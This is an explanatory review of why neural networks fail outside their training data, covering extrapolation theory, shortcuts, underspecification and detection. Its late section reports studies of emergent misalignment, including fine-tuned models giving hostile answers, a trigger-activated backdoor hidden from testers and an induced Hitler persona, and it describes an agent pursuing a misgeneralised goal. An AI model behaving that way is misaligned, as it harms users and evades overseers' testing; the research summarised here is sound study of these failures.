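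Few interesting problems are linear, but many consist of linear steps joined by a simple nonlinear operation. To find the shortest route through a network of roads, the Bellman–Ford algorithm repeatedly updates the distance to each junction u:

new distance to u = minimum over neighbours v of (distance to v + length of the road from v to u).

A graph neural network has a similar form. It applies a small learned network to each pair of connected points and combines the results at each point. If the architecture combines them by taking the minimum, the learned network only has to add two numbers, which is a linear operation. More often the architecture adds the results, so the learned network has to approximate the minimum, which is nonlinear. Xu and colleagues tested both designs on graphs with sizes, structures and road lengths that were missing from training, and the one that took the minimum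 extrapolated much better. Errors rose when the training graphs had very few or very many connections.

The nonlinear operation can go into the inputs instead. A network that predicts how bodies move under gravity normally receives their masses, positions and velocities, and it extrapolates badly to new masses and distances. Xu and colleagues gave the network, for each pair of bodies, the quantity m(x′ − x)/|x′ − x|³, where m and x′ are the mass and position of the attracting body and x is the position of the other. Choosing this quantity required already knowing Newton's law. It adds no information, since it can be computed from the original inputs, but it leaves only linear steps to learn. Extrapolation improved considerably, while accuracy within the training range changed much less.

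An activation function that matches the target can also help a network extrapolate, though not reliably. A network with one hidden layer and a squaring activation function extrapolated quadratic targets well, but a four-layer network with the same activation function did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers.

### Drift towards a constant

With most pictures, a network's outputs level off instead of continuing along straight lines. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that outputs tend to approach a constant as inputs become less like the training data. The constant is usually close to the answer that would minimise the training loss if the network had to give the same one for every input. For a network that estimates ages from faces with squared error, that is the average age in the training set. For a classifier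 with ten equally common classes, it is a probability of 10% for each.

They trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on shifted versions.

| Training data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs with artificial corruptions |
| ImageNet photographs, 200 classes | Artistic renditions and sketches |
| Product pictures of furniture | Ordinary photographs, clip art and art |
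| 17 classes of living things | New subclasses of the same classes |
| 26 classes of non-living things | New subclasses of the same classes |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users |
| Images of skin lesions | Patients from other countries |
| Faces, with ages | Blurred faces |

To measure the size of each shift, Kang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate the training inputs from the test inputs. It scored 0.5 if it could not tell them apart and 1 if it always could. Across five training runs for each network, the network's outputs were generally closer to the constant when the classifier's score was higher. The pattern held for three loss functions, and for convolutional networks (the usual design for images) and transformers. It also fits Schott and colleagues' finding that networks tested on factor values above the training range gave answers too close to the training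 average.

Each layer of a network multiplies the list of numbers it receives by a table of weights and adds constants. For familiar inputs, these lists lie mostly along a few directions, and the weights respond mainly to those directions. An unfamiliar input produces a list that lies partly along other directions, so the layer passes on a weaker signal. This weakening compounds across layers. If each of ten layers passed on 70% of the usual signal, only about 3% would be left at the end. The output would then depend almost entirely on the added constants. In the networks that Kang and colleagues examined, these constants alone produced something close to the best single answer to give for every input. They measured the weakening in small networks for digits and CIFAR-10 and in a larger one for ImageNet.

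Their theory covers a simpler case, a deep ReLU classifier with two classes and at most one bias term, at the output. That bias is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples nearest the decision boundary. It matches the best constant answer only if those examples have about the same mix of labels as the whole training set, and they may not.

Some inputs instead move the outputs away from the constant. This happened when Kang and colleagues altered images of digits to mislead a classifier, and the internal signals grew as well. Blurring faces moved age estimates towards the constant, but adding speckled noise moved them away from it, towards higher ages. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. The evidence from Amazon reviews is weaker than the rest because the shifted test set kept only reviews that the network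 had misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less sure of their mistakes, so this selection alone would push the outputs towards the constant.

Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of result to architecture. Classifiers convert their outputs to probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, and many networks contain normalisation layers, which keep internal values within bounds. Rocha and colleagues limit their claim about runaway errors to networks with neither feature. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Kang and colleagues found the same shrinkage in networks without normalisation, and some of their networks predicted numbers with no upper limit.

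The direction of the shift seems at least as important. In a ReLU network without added constants, doubling every input doubles the output. The networks in Kang and colleagues' theory are of this type except for a constant added at the end, so their outputs grow without limit along any ray from the origin where the output before that constant is not zero, much as in the theorem on linear extrapolation. The theory avoids this by considering only inputs up to a fixed size. A sketch of a dog is an input of ordinary size, but it points in a direction unfamiliar to a network trained on photographs, and the signal shrinks there.

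Errors from straight-line extrapolation are therefore the main danger when a network receives a few physical quantities, such as temperature or load, and one of them goes far out of range. With pictures and text, where the size of the input is limited, the output is more likely to drift towards a constant. In both cases the output no longer tracks the target, but drift towards a constant is harder to notice because an average age, for example, looks much less suspicious than an age of 900.

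### A prediction as a sum over training examples

A result from 2020 seems to offer critics something more general. Pedro Domingos proved that the output of any model trained by gradient descent is a sum of contributions from its training examples. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, restate the theorem for infinitely small training steps:

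f(x) at the end = f(x) at the start − (1/N) Σₙ ∫ Kₜ(x, xₙ) · ℓ′ₙ(t) dt.

Here Kₜ is the tangent kernel computed from the network's weights at time t, and ℓ′ₙ(t) is the slope of the loss on example n with respect to the output. The integral of Kₜ over all of training is the path kernel. The proof needs little more than the chain rule. Each step changes the weights by a sum over training examples, and the resulting change in the output at x is a sum over weights. Grouping the terms by example instead of by weight gives the result.

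The one-weight model illustrates the formula. The slope of its output with respect to w is the input itself, so K(100, 2) = 100 × 2 = 200. Training on the single example, with input 2, raised w from 1 to 3, and over that time the error term, −ℓ′, added up to 1. The output for the input 100 started at 100, so the formula gives a final output of 100 + 200 × 1 = 300, which matches the trained weight times the input, 3 × 100.

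Domingos concluded that such models are approximately kernel machines, which store their training examples and compare new inputs with them. These models can still do more than interpolate. A sum over training examples can lie far outside the range of the training outputs, because the similarity K can grow without limit. For example, the one-weight model outputs 300 after training on a single example whose target was 6. The formula also allows successful extrapolation whenever K has the right form.

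Another objection to calling the network a kernel machine is that its coefficients depend on the input. An ordinary kernel machine gives each training example one coefficient and uses it for every new input. In Domingos's formula, Kₜ changes during training, and each error is weighted by how similar x and xₙ were when the error occurred. Writing the result as a coefficient times the path kernel therefore requires different coefficients for different inputs, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. Almost any function can be written this way, so the form alone hardly restricts what a network can compute. The objection doesn't apply when K stays fixed, as in the one-weight model and in infinitely wide networks.

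Guo and colleagues extend the theorem to the training procedures used in practice, which estimate the slopes from random batches of examples and take steps of finite size. Their version describes the output averaged over the random batches, with an error proportional to the step size. It assumes smooth activation functions, so it excludes ReLU. In their experiments on simple examples, the kernel changed during training until it grouped inputs by class. This strengthens the objection, because a changing kernel makes the coefficients depend on the input.

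They also report that gaps in the rank of the gradients (the number of independent directions they span) can reveal when a network will fail to extrapolate. The formula suggests why. If the gradient at a new input x is perpendicular to the gradients at all training inputs throughout training, every Kₜ(x, xₙ) is zero and the output stays at its random starting value. The corner pixel that was black in every training picture is a partial example, because the gradient for the weights attached to it is zero at every training input.

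### Smooth activations and physical laws

Smooth activation functions remove the creases, but the network's output still takes a simple form far from the data. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, proved that a network with one input and tanh or sigmoid units (sigmoid is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1) approaches a constant exponentially fast as the input goes to plus or minus infinity. They informally describe this as happening at the border of the training data, but their proof does not show that. For example, a unit that computes tanh(0.01x) is still almost linear at x = 10 and flattens out only when x is in the hundreds. When Rocha and colleagues fitted a sigmoid network to x² between −3 and 3, its output kept rising past 9, the largest value of x² in that range, and levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

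GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers, approaches zero on one side and a straight line on the other. A GELU network needs units facing both ways to fit a parabola, and each group produces a straight line on its own side. In one network of 64 units trained on x², 34 faced one way and 30 the other. Its final slopes were 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left, and at x = 200 it output about 1,100 instead of 40,000. Rocha and colleagues saw growth on both sides in 14 of 15 networks. Close to the data, however, the GELU network followed the parabola better than the ReLU and sigmoid networks did.

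Dakhmouche and Gorji contrast these networks with physical laws such as the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe both smooth and turbulent flow. A network trained only on smooth flow predicts turbulence very badly. They attribute the difference to "structural variability", the variety of differential equations that a model's building blocks satisfy. The sine function, for instance, satisfies y″ = −y, and an equation of this kind needs a second derivative to produce oscillation. The formulas of physics use many kinds of function, while a standard network repeats one activation function.

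Their general theorem does not establish this explanation. They prove that a model whose building blocks lack variety can be arbitrarily far from some function that fits the data. But the proof requires all the building blocks to satisfy one fixed linear differential equation with constant coefficients, and tanh satisfies no such equation. The proof also measures the distance on an interval that contains the data, so the theorem isn't really about extrapolation.

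The experimental support is mixed. The modified architecture that did better on the sine but worse on tanh adds variety by combining subnetworks of different depths. On electricity data, averaged over three runs, it cut the mean squared error by 23% over the shortest forecasting window (from 15.0 to 11.5) but by only 1% over the longest (from 12.18 to 12.04). Because the advantage shrank as the forecast lengthened, this is weak evidence that the architecture fixes poor extrapolation.

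### Must the network contain the exact rule?

Rocha and colleagues propose a general criterion, which they call exactness at inference. Under this criterion, a system generalises to an input outside its training distribution only if the representation it uses for that input is structurally equivalent to the mechanism that generated the data. The representation's parts and operations must correspond to those of the mechanism, so that the two agree everywhere by construction. A computer that multiplies x by x meets the criterion for x², apart from rounding, but an approximation made of flat pieces does not, however small its error on the training data.

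The data must also determine which exact rule is right. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth perfectly, but if the training data include only three of them, training cannot determine where the other 47 belong.

The criterion helps predict where a system will fail. Rocha and colleagues trained a set of networks on the function 1/r², where r is the distance from a centre. These networks computed r exactly from the coordinates and learned only the mapping from r to 1/r². At new angles, which the built-in calculation of r handles, their error was 0.046, about the same as at familiar angles. At new distances, where they relied on the learned mapping, their error was 4.88, worse than the 2.42 of ordinary networks.

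In another test the target was sin(x² + y²), again tested at new distances from the centre. Networks with a sine activation function fitted the training data far better than ReLU networks, but their error at new distances was still between 1.10 and 1.31, against 2.33 for ReLU. Predicting zero everywhere would have given a smaller error, since the target stays between −1 and 1. A program that searched through formulas found sin(x² + y²) and was accurate to about sixteen decimal places at the distant test points. But sine was among the functions it could use, and without sine it returned a wrong formula.

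Rocha and colleagues say that their criterion of structural equivalence is not a theorem. It is close to true by definition if "generalises" means "agrees exactly at any distance", but too strict if the word has its usual meaning of giving good answers on new inputs. Newton's law of gravity is not structurally equivalent to the real mechanism, which general relativity describes better, yet astronomers used it to find Neptune in 1846, far outside the orbits that Newton had data on. Rocha and colleagues could reply that they only require equivalence to the mechanism "as the problem presents it", but then someone has to decide which details of the mechanism count.

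An approximate network can even be right arbitrarily far from its training data if the question is coarse enough. For example, the network whose last piece is 5x − 6 can be used to decide whether x² is greater than 20. The true boundary is at about 4.47, but the network's is at 5.2. Its answer is wrong between those two values and right for every larger x, even though its estimate of x² keeps getting worse. Classification often needs only a coarse answer like this, which may be part of why image classifiers do well on so many new pictures.

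The usefulness of a numerical prediction outside the data depends on how fast its error grows and how much error the user can tolerate. A ReLU network that leaves the data with the correct slope of 6 is within 1% of x² up to about x = 3.33 and within 10% up to about 4.39. Ziyin and colleagues' network continued the sine wave at a slightly wrong height, an error that doesn't grow with distance from the data. A slightly wrong frequency is worse because its error accumulates. If the frequency is off by 0.1%, the prediction is half a cycle out after 500 cycles, even though the formula has the right form.

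Rocha and colleagues name several results that would count against their criterion. One is that more data alone steadily improves a network's performance outside the training distribution, on a target the network cannot represent exactly. The slow improvement that Adcock and colleagues saw on distant distributions is some evidence of this, but experiments of limited size cannot show that it would continue. For the parabola, the improvement stops at the limit of 49.

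The case for exactness is strongest when a system feeds its own outputs back in as inputs. Suppose each step adds an error of at most ε and multiplies any error it receives by at most L. After n steps the total error is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹).

With ε = 0.0001, this limit is about 105 after twenty steps if L = 2, but it never reaches 0.0002 if L = ½. An approximate network can be good enough for a long chain of steps if the process damps errors, but not if it magnifies them. In that case even an exact formula needs exact starting values, which measurements seldom provide.

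## Why the failures are hard to predict

Some failures of neural networks are easy to foresee. Anyone who knows that a ReLU network extrapolates in a straight line can predict that it will fall short of a parabola, and roughly by how much. Critics who call the failures unpredictable have other cases in mind, and may mean that the training data do not determine which rule a network learns, that networks with equal test scores behave differently elsewhere, or that one cannot tell from a network's output when it is wrong. There is good evidence for each of these claims, but also a good deal against the one about test scores.

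### What the training data leave open

The network that failed to continue the sine wave took x as its input. Aguilar and colleagues also trained an otherwise identical network that took sin x and cos x instead. Over the next period, the second network's error was 0.3%, the same as on the training range, while the first network's was 155.9%.

The pair (sin x, cos x) gives a point on a circle. The point goes round the circle once as x runs from −π to π, then repeats the same positions. At x = 7, for example, the two inputs are identical to those at 7 − 2π, or about 0.72, which lies in the training range, so the network interpolates instead of extrapolating.

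This works only because somebody chose periodic inputs. If the data had come from the polynomial that imitates the sine, the same predictions would have been off by 99.8% over the next period. Nobody could have chosen the right inputs by comparing training errors, since both networks had an error of 0.3% on the training data.

Cross-validation is a more careful test within the training range, and it helps, but not enough. Engineers repeatedly set aside a different part of the training data, train on the rest and test on the part they set aside. Aguilar and colleagues did this 300 times on data from the sine, with four choices of input: sine and cosine, powers of x up to x⁷, powers up to x⁹, and x alone. Cross-validation selected sine and cosine 81.3% of the time and one of the two sets of powers otherwise. Testing on a narrow strip just past the training range selected sine and cosine every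 time, but that requires some data from past the range.

Slightly wrong inputs can even give a lower error on the training distribution than the right ones. On a problem with several periodic inputs, Aguilar and colleagues used sines and cosines whose frequency was 10% too low. The average error was 0.004 on the training distribution and 0.258 outside it. With the exact frequency, it was 0.008 both on the training distribution and outside it.

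Even with the right inputs, a network may extrapolate poorly. By Kepler's third law, the logarithm of a planet's orbital period is a linear function of the logarithms of its distance from its star and the star's mass. Aguilar and colleagues trained models on planets that orbit within half the Earth's distance from the Sun and tested them on planets further out. A network that received the raw quantities had an error of 79.0%, and one that received the logarithms still had an error of 60.9%. A linear fit to the same logarithms had an error of only 3.8%.

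### Shortcuts

With photographs and text, nobody can write down the rival rules as neatly as a sine and a polynomial. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) named the usual form of the problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. In their simplest example, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network correctly classified new pictures with the same placement. When the stars and moons swapped places, it still classified them by position and got them wrong.

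Researchers have since found many shortcuts in real data. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists several, including image backgrounds, rare words in texts and doctors' rules of thumb in medical data.

Sometimes using a shortcut is the best way to fit the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photographs did not show, so a network that ignored the ink could have scored worse on held-out pictures. When the rest of the picture contains enough information to give the right answer, a network that avoids the shortcut could score just as well, but the standard test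 does not favour it.

A network's reliance on a shortcut can be detectable after training. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) studied Waterbirds, an image dataset in which most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. A standard network classified only 57.3% of pictures correctly in its worst group. Kumar's explanation is that the network fits most training pictures with one shared rule but has to fit the exceptions one by one, which makes their classification fragile. Kumar applied a fixed disturbance to every training picture and found that the pictures whose classification changed were far more likely to be exceptions. Rebalancing the training data in favour of these pictures raised the worst group's accuracy to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true group labels were used for rebalancing.

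This method works only if the data contain exceptions, and the pictures of stars and moons contained none. Researchers find other shortcuts only when a model makes mistakes. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collects shortcuts that mislead models when they answer questions about images. The early steps of the search relied on one model, GPT-4o, so the collection may be missing other kinds of shortcuts.

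A network can also learn a shortcut in place of the intended goal. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, and training strengthens whatever behaviour leads to reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character gets past obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still cleared the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end.

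Throughout training, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" had earned the agent the same rewards. The agent remained competent but pursued the wrong goal, which is a very different failure from a straight line that falls short of a parabola. Once somebody knew about the problem, they could easily make the agent much less likely to miss the coin by moving it in a small share of the training levels. For most tasks, though, nobody has a list of all the goals that would have earned the same rewards.

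### Equal scores, different behaviour

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models with nearly the same held-out score. Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic, with no neural network in it. The model has two unknown numbers: β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D, the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. While almost everybody is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate

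β − 1/D.

Early case counts therefore determine this difference, but not β and D separately. Infections initially grow at a rate of 0.2 a day both with β = 0.7 and D = 2 and with β = 0.25 and D = 20. But an infected person initially infects β × D others, which is 1.4 with the short infectious period and 5 with the long one. In the model, about 5% of the population is infectious at the peak with the short period and about 48% with the long one. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early data by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the value of D they started from.

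They then looked for the same effect in large image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. They also took BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection of photographs, and fine-tuned 30 copies of it, meaning they trained them further on a narrower task. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

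| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions and settings) | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Prior training made BiT much more accurate on every test, but its copies still differed more on the altered photographs than on the ordinary ones. Within each group of copies, scores on the ordinary photographs were a poor predictor of which copy would do best on the altered ones.

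The ObjectNet row makes the failures look more predictable than they are. The copies of ResNet-50 had nearly identical scores on ObjectNet, but two copies gave different answers to 51% of the pictures on average, compared with about 25% for ordinary pictures of the same classes. One can therefore forecast quite well how many mistakes a copy will make, but not which pictures it will get wrong.

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar pattern in a medical system intended for real use, a network that detects diabetic eye disease. The performance of ten copies of the network varied more on images from a new type of camera than on the standard test. Some extra variation was likely because the new camera supplied only 287 images, but sample size does not easily explain a difference this large (p = 0.007). The problem is not limited to neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues also built 1,000 linear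 formulas for predicting eye pressure from genetic data. The formulas did about equally well on people from the mainly British population that supplied the training data, but their performance varied widely on other participants. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.135.

The most extreme figures come from language. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early transformer, 100 times to decide whether one sentence implies another. They changed only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top. On held-out pairs of sentences, the 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two versions gave the same answer to an average of 93.1% of the pairs.

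One shortcut in this task is to answer yes whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. It fails on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". The versions scored between 0% and 66.2% on these pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

BERT is tiny by present standards, so these rates are weak evidence about the language models now in use. Researchers built the test set because they had guessed, correctly, that networks would rely on shared words, but they could not tell from the held-out score how strongly any one version would do so. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes follow-up work on the same 100 versions. The ones that relied on shared words and the ones that handled grammar better lay in separate basins of the loss, with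 a ridge of higher loss between them. Examining the weights could therefore reveal differences between versions that the ordinary test missed.

### When test scores do predict

For many shifts, a model's accuracy on ordinary test data closely predicts its accuracy on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from old methods such as nearest neighbours to modern networks. When they plotted each model's accuracy on held-out data against its accuracy on a shifted test set, rescaling both axes with the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution (Φ⁻¹), the points fell close to a straight line. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation on a newly collected set of similar pictures and 99.0% on pictures with artificial fog. For satellite images from later years, it accounted for 98.4%.

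Changing a model's size, training time or number of training examples moved the model along the line but seldom off it. Prior training on other data moved models off the line in some cases, such as photographs from wildlife cameras in new places, but not in others.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why this happens. Suppose that each of two classes is a round cloud of points in a space with many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the width of the clouds by γ, and also pushes the centres in a random direction. For any linear classifier that does not depend on that direction, they proved that

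Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy).

If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 84% accuracy falls to about 76%, and one with 97.7% falls to about 92%. The push in a random direction has little effect on accuracy, because in many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to the one the classifier uses. An adversary who knew the classifier could choose a direction that lowers its accuracy, and the results would then no longer fall on the line.

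These results are compatible with underspecification, because Miller and colleagues compared models with very different scores, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models with equal scores. A line can fit the overall trend well and still leave some scatter, and on ObjectNet the scatter in accuracy was small. For many shifts, ordinary test scores give some information about performance elsewhere.

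But the line is of limited use for forecasting because its slope depends on the shift. To draw it, someone has to test several models on labelled examples from the new distribution, which is impossible for a situation that has not yet arisen.

Under some shifts, there is no linear relationship between a model's accuracy on familiar data and its accuracy on new data. Camelyon17 consists of images of breast cancer tissue from several hospitals. Among models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals, Miller and colleagues found accuracies at a new hospital ranging from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. At least part of the cause is that hospitals stain tissue differently. Aguilar and colleagues trained a network from scratch on three of the hospitals and measured how often it ranked a random tumour image above a random normal one. At a new hospital, the figure was 75.4%,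 with a standard deviation of 5.9 points over five runs. When they first converted every image to a common stain, it rose to 98.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points.

Under other conditions, networks that are more accurate on the original distribution can be less accurate on a new one. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region partly predicted the label, and corrupted labels with a probability of one half. They found this negative relation among networks that had memorised every training label, including the wrong ones. The relation was positive again when the labels were clean, or when training stopped before the network had memorised the wrong ones.

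To memorise a wrong label, a network has to use irrelevant details of the image, which a distribution shift can change. More data brings more wrong labels to memorise. In a simpler linear experiment, Sanyal and colleagues found that larger noisy datasets raised accuracy on the original distribution and lowered it on the new one. But corrupting half the labels is extreme, and in their experiments with coloured digits, accuracy on the two distributions stayed positively correlated at low corruption rates.

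Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, also found downward slopes in several datasets. As a result, they point out, researchers who keep only the models with the best ordinary scores will miss the ones that do best outside the training distribution.

Success on one kind of unfamiliar data is weak evidence that a model will succeed on another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) examines this for two families of language models, OLMo2 and OPT, after removing the part of each score explained by accuracy on familiar data. Whether success on one shifted test went with success on another depended on the model.

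### Confidence far from the data

Wrong answers would do less harm if they came with low confidence. A classifier converts its scores for the possible answers into probabilities, and its confidence is the highest of these. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* that a ReLU classifier's confidence almost always approaches 100% as the input moves farther from the training data in any direction.

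The proof relies on the outermost flat pieces, which continue forever. With two classes, the probability of the leading one is

1 / (1 + e^(−gap)),

where the gap is the difference between the two scores. On the last piece both scores are straight lines, so unless their slopes are equal, the gap grows in proportion to the distance. Suppose it is 0.2 times the distance. At a distance of 5 the confidence is 73%, and at 50 it is 99.995%, although the evidence for the leading class has not improved at all.

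The theorem concerns inputs whose magnitude keeps growing. For unfamiliar images of ordinary magnitude, the drift towards a constant output that Kang and colleagues found usually lowers a classifier's confidence. Confidence is therefore a better guide for images than the theorem might suggest, but it is still far from dependable.

Another safeguard is an ensemble, a group of networks trained from different starting weights. Disagreement among them serves as a warning. D'Amour and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles detected out-of-distribution inputs effectively, but Rocha and colleagues found a case where ensembles fail badly. They trained six networks on the function sin(x² + y²), using 1,200 points at distances between 1 and 2.2 from the centre, and tested them between 2.2 and 4.

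The function depends only on u = x² + y² and repeats whenever u increases by 2π. At a distance of 3 from the origin, u is 9. Subtracting 2π gives about 2.72, which is the value of u at a distance of 1.65, inside the training range. Anyone who knows the period can therefore use the training data to find the function's value at a distance of 3. The same is true at distances between about 2.70 and 3.34 and beyond 3.68. These two bands contained 56.3% of the distant test points.

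The ensemble had an average error of 4.43 on the answerable points and 4.21 on the rest, even though the function stays between −1 and 1. In both cases, the disagreement between the six networks was only about a quarter of their error, so it greatly understated how wrong they were. For the ordinary networks trained on 1/r², the disagreement at new distances was 9% of the error. The networks agree because they all continue in straight lines in much the same direction.

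Distance from the training data was no better at identifying the answerable points. On average, answerable points were further from the nearest training point (1.16) than unanswerable ones (0.82), because the data do not determine the answer in the band just outside the training range. A detector that rejects distant points would be more likely to reject answerable points than unanswerable ones.

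Rocha and colleagues call these rejections false, but they are mistakes only if a better model is available. The ensemble's answers at those points were terrible, so a detector that rejected them would have protected the user. Calling the points "answerable" also assumes that the function is periodic. The training points cover 61% of one period, so the function never repeats within the data. The period comes from the formula that the search program found with sine among its building blocks. Someone who assumed a polynomial would have drawn the bands elsewhere or not at all.

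### The state of detection

Detecting out-of-distribution inputs has become a large field of research. Detectors use a network's confidence, the distance between its internal values for a new input and those for the training examples, or a separate model of the data. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, recommends using them to flag inputs that need a closer look. It also describes today's very large models as still limited by their training data and liable to make confident errors on rare cases and shifted inputs. It reports that fine-tuning a language model on in-distribution data can improve detection. In another method, for images, a language model invents classes that resemble the known ones but lie outside them, and the detector compares unfamiliar images with these classes.

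Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. When a classifier is trained to separate cats from dogs, its confidence measures how clearly an input falls on one side of the boundary between them, not whether the input is a cat or dog at all. The classifier may be highly confident about a picture of an aeroplane if the aeroplane happens to have some feature that separates cats from dogs. It may also have low confidence about a blurry photograph of a small dog, even if the training data contained plenty of blurry dogs.

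*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) points out that many detectors fail on inputs with a strong shortcut, because the model remains highly confident in its wrong answer. A detector might treat a cow-shaped rock in a green field as familiar for the same reason that the network calls it a cow. Detectors can still reduce unnoticed errors, but an answer may be unsafe to use even if the detector doesn't flag the input.

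### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Language models can behave unexpectedly even on ordinary questions, which a detector of unusual inputs would not flag. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the reply contains an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were hostile or harmful, including some in favour of enslaving humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

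A control experiment ruled out the code itself as the cause. The replies contained the same flaws, but the users asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, and the fine-tuned model did not become hostile. The difference seems to come from what the examples imply about whoever is writing the replies. In another version, the replies contained flaws only when a particular marker appeared in the request. The model then gave harmful answers when the marker was present and almost never without it, so a tester who did not know the marker would have found almost nothing wrong.

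In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of answers were harmful, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion weights. They also mention that experts surveyed before the original result came out had not expected it.

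*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, explains part of this. They compared the internal activity of models before and after such fine-tuning and found several directions in that activity that correspond to kinds of character. One of these, which they call a toxic persona, had the strongest influence on the harmful answers, and its activity helped to predict which models would become misaligned. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to undo most of the change.

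In a later piece, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues studied why training produces a general change when a narrow one would fit the examples. They trained a model to give bad advice only about medicine, but they had to add a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. The general change fitted the training examples with a smaller adjustment to the weights and was more robust to random disturbances. Gradient descent has an inductive bias towards the general change, much as a ReLU network has one towards straight lines.

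Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also change a model's behavior in unexpected ways. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the outdated names of about 200 bird species, taken from a nineteenth-century book. The model then often answered questions on unrelated subjects as if it were still the nineteenth century, for instance by naming the electrical telegraph as a recent invention. They also fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography but did not individually identify him, and the model took on his persona.

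These results make sense in hindsight, because a nineteenth-century setting explains a list of nineteenth-century bird names well, and a model with broad prior training has already learned about the period. But "use old names for birds" fits the list equally well, and most people would probably have expected the model to learn that instead. Inspecting a model's internal values can reveal a change of persona after fine-tuning, but only if someone thinks to look for that persona.

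## Latent space: similarity for a network and for a person

People who expected the model trained on old bird names to learn only bird names were relying on their own sense of similarity. The critics' third premise is that similarity is different for a network, so people cannot foresee the network's errors. Researchers have directly tested whether similarity differs between networks and people, mostly with pictures.

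### How training places inputs

The list of numbers that an input produces at a given layer of a network is its vector, and latent space is the space of all such lists. In a classifier, the last hidden layer produces a vector z, and the score for each class c is w_c · z, where w_c is that class's own list of weights. (The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products.) If p_c is the resulting probability for class c, the usual loss is −log p_y, where y is the correct class. This loss falls fastest if z moves in the direction

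w_y − Σ p_c w_c, summed over all classes c.

Gradient descent moves z indirectly, by adjusting the earlier layers so that z shifts roughly in this direction. The first term pulls z towards the weights of the correct class, and the second pushes it away from the weights of classes that currently get a high probability. Because the first term pulls the z of every picture labelled "hand" towards the same weights, pictures of hands end up close together.

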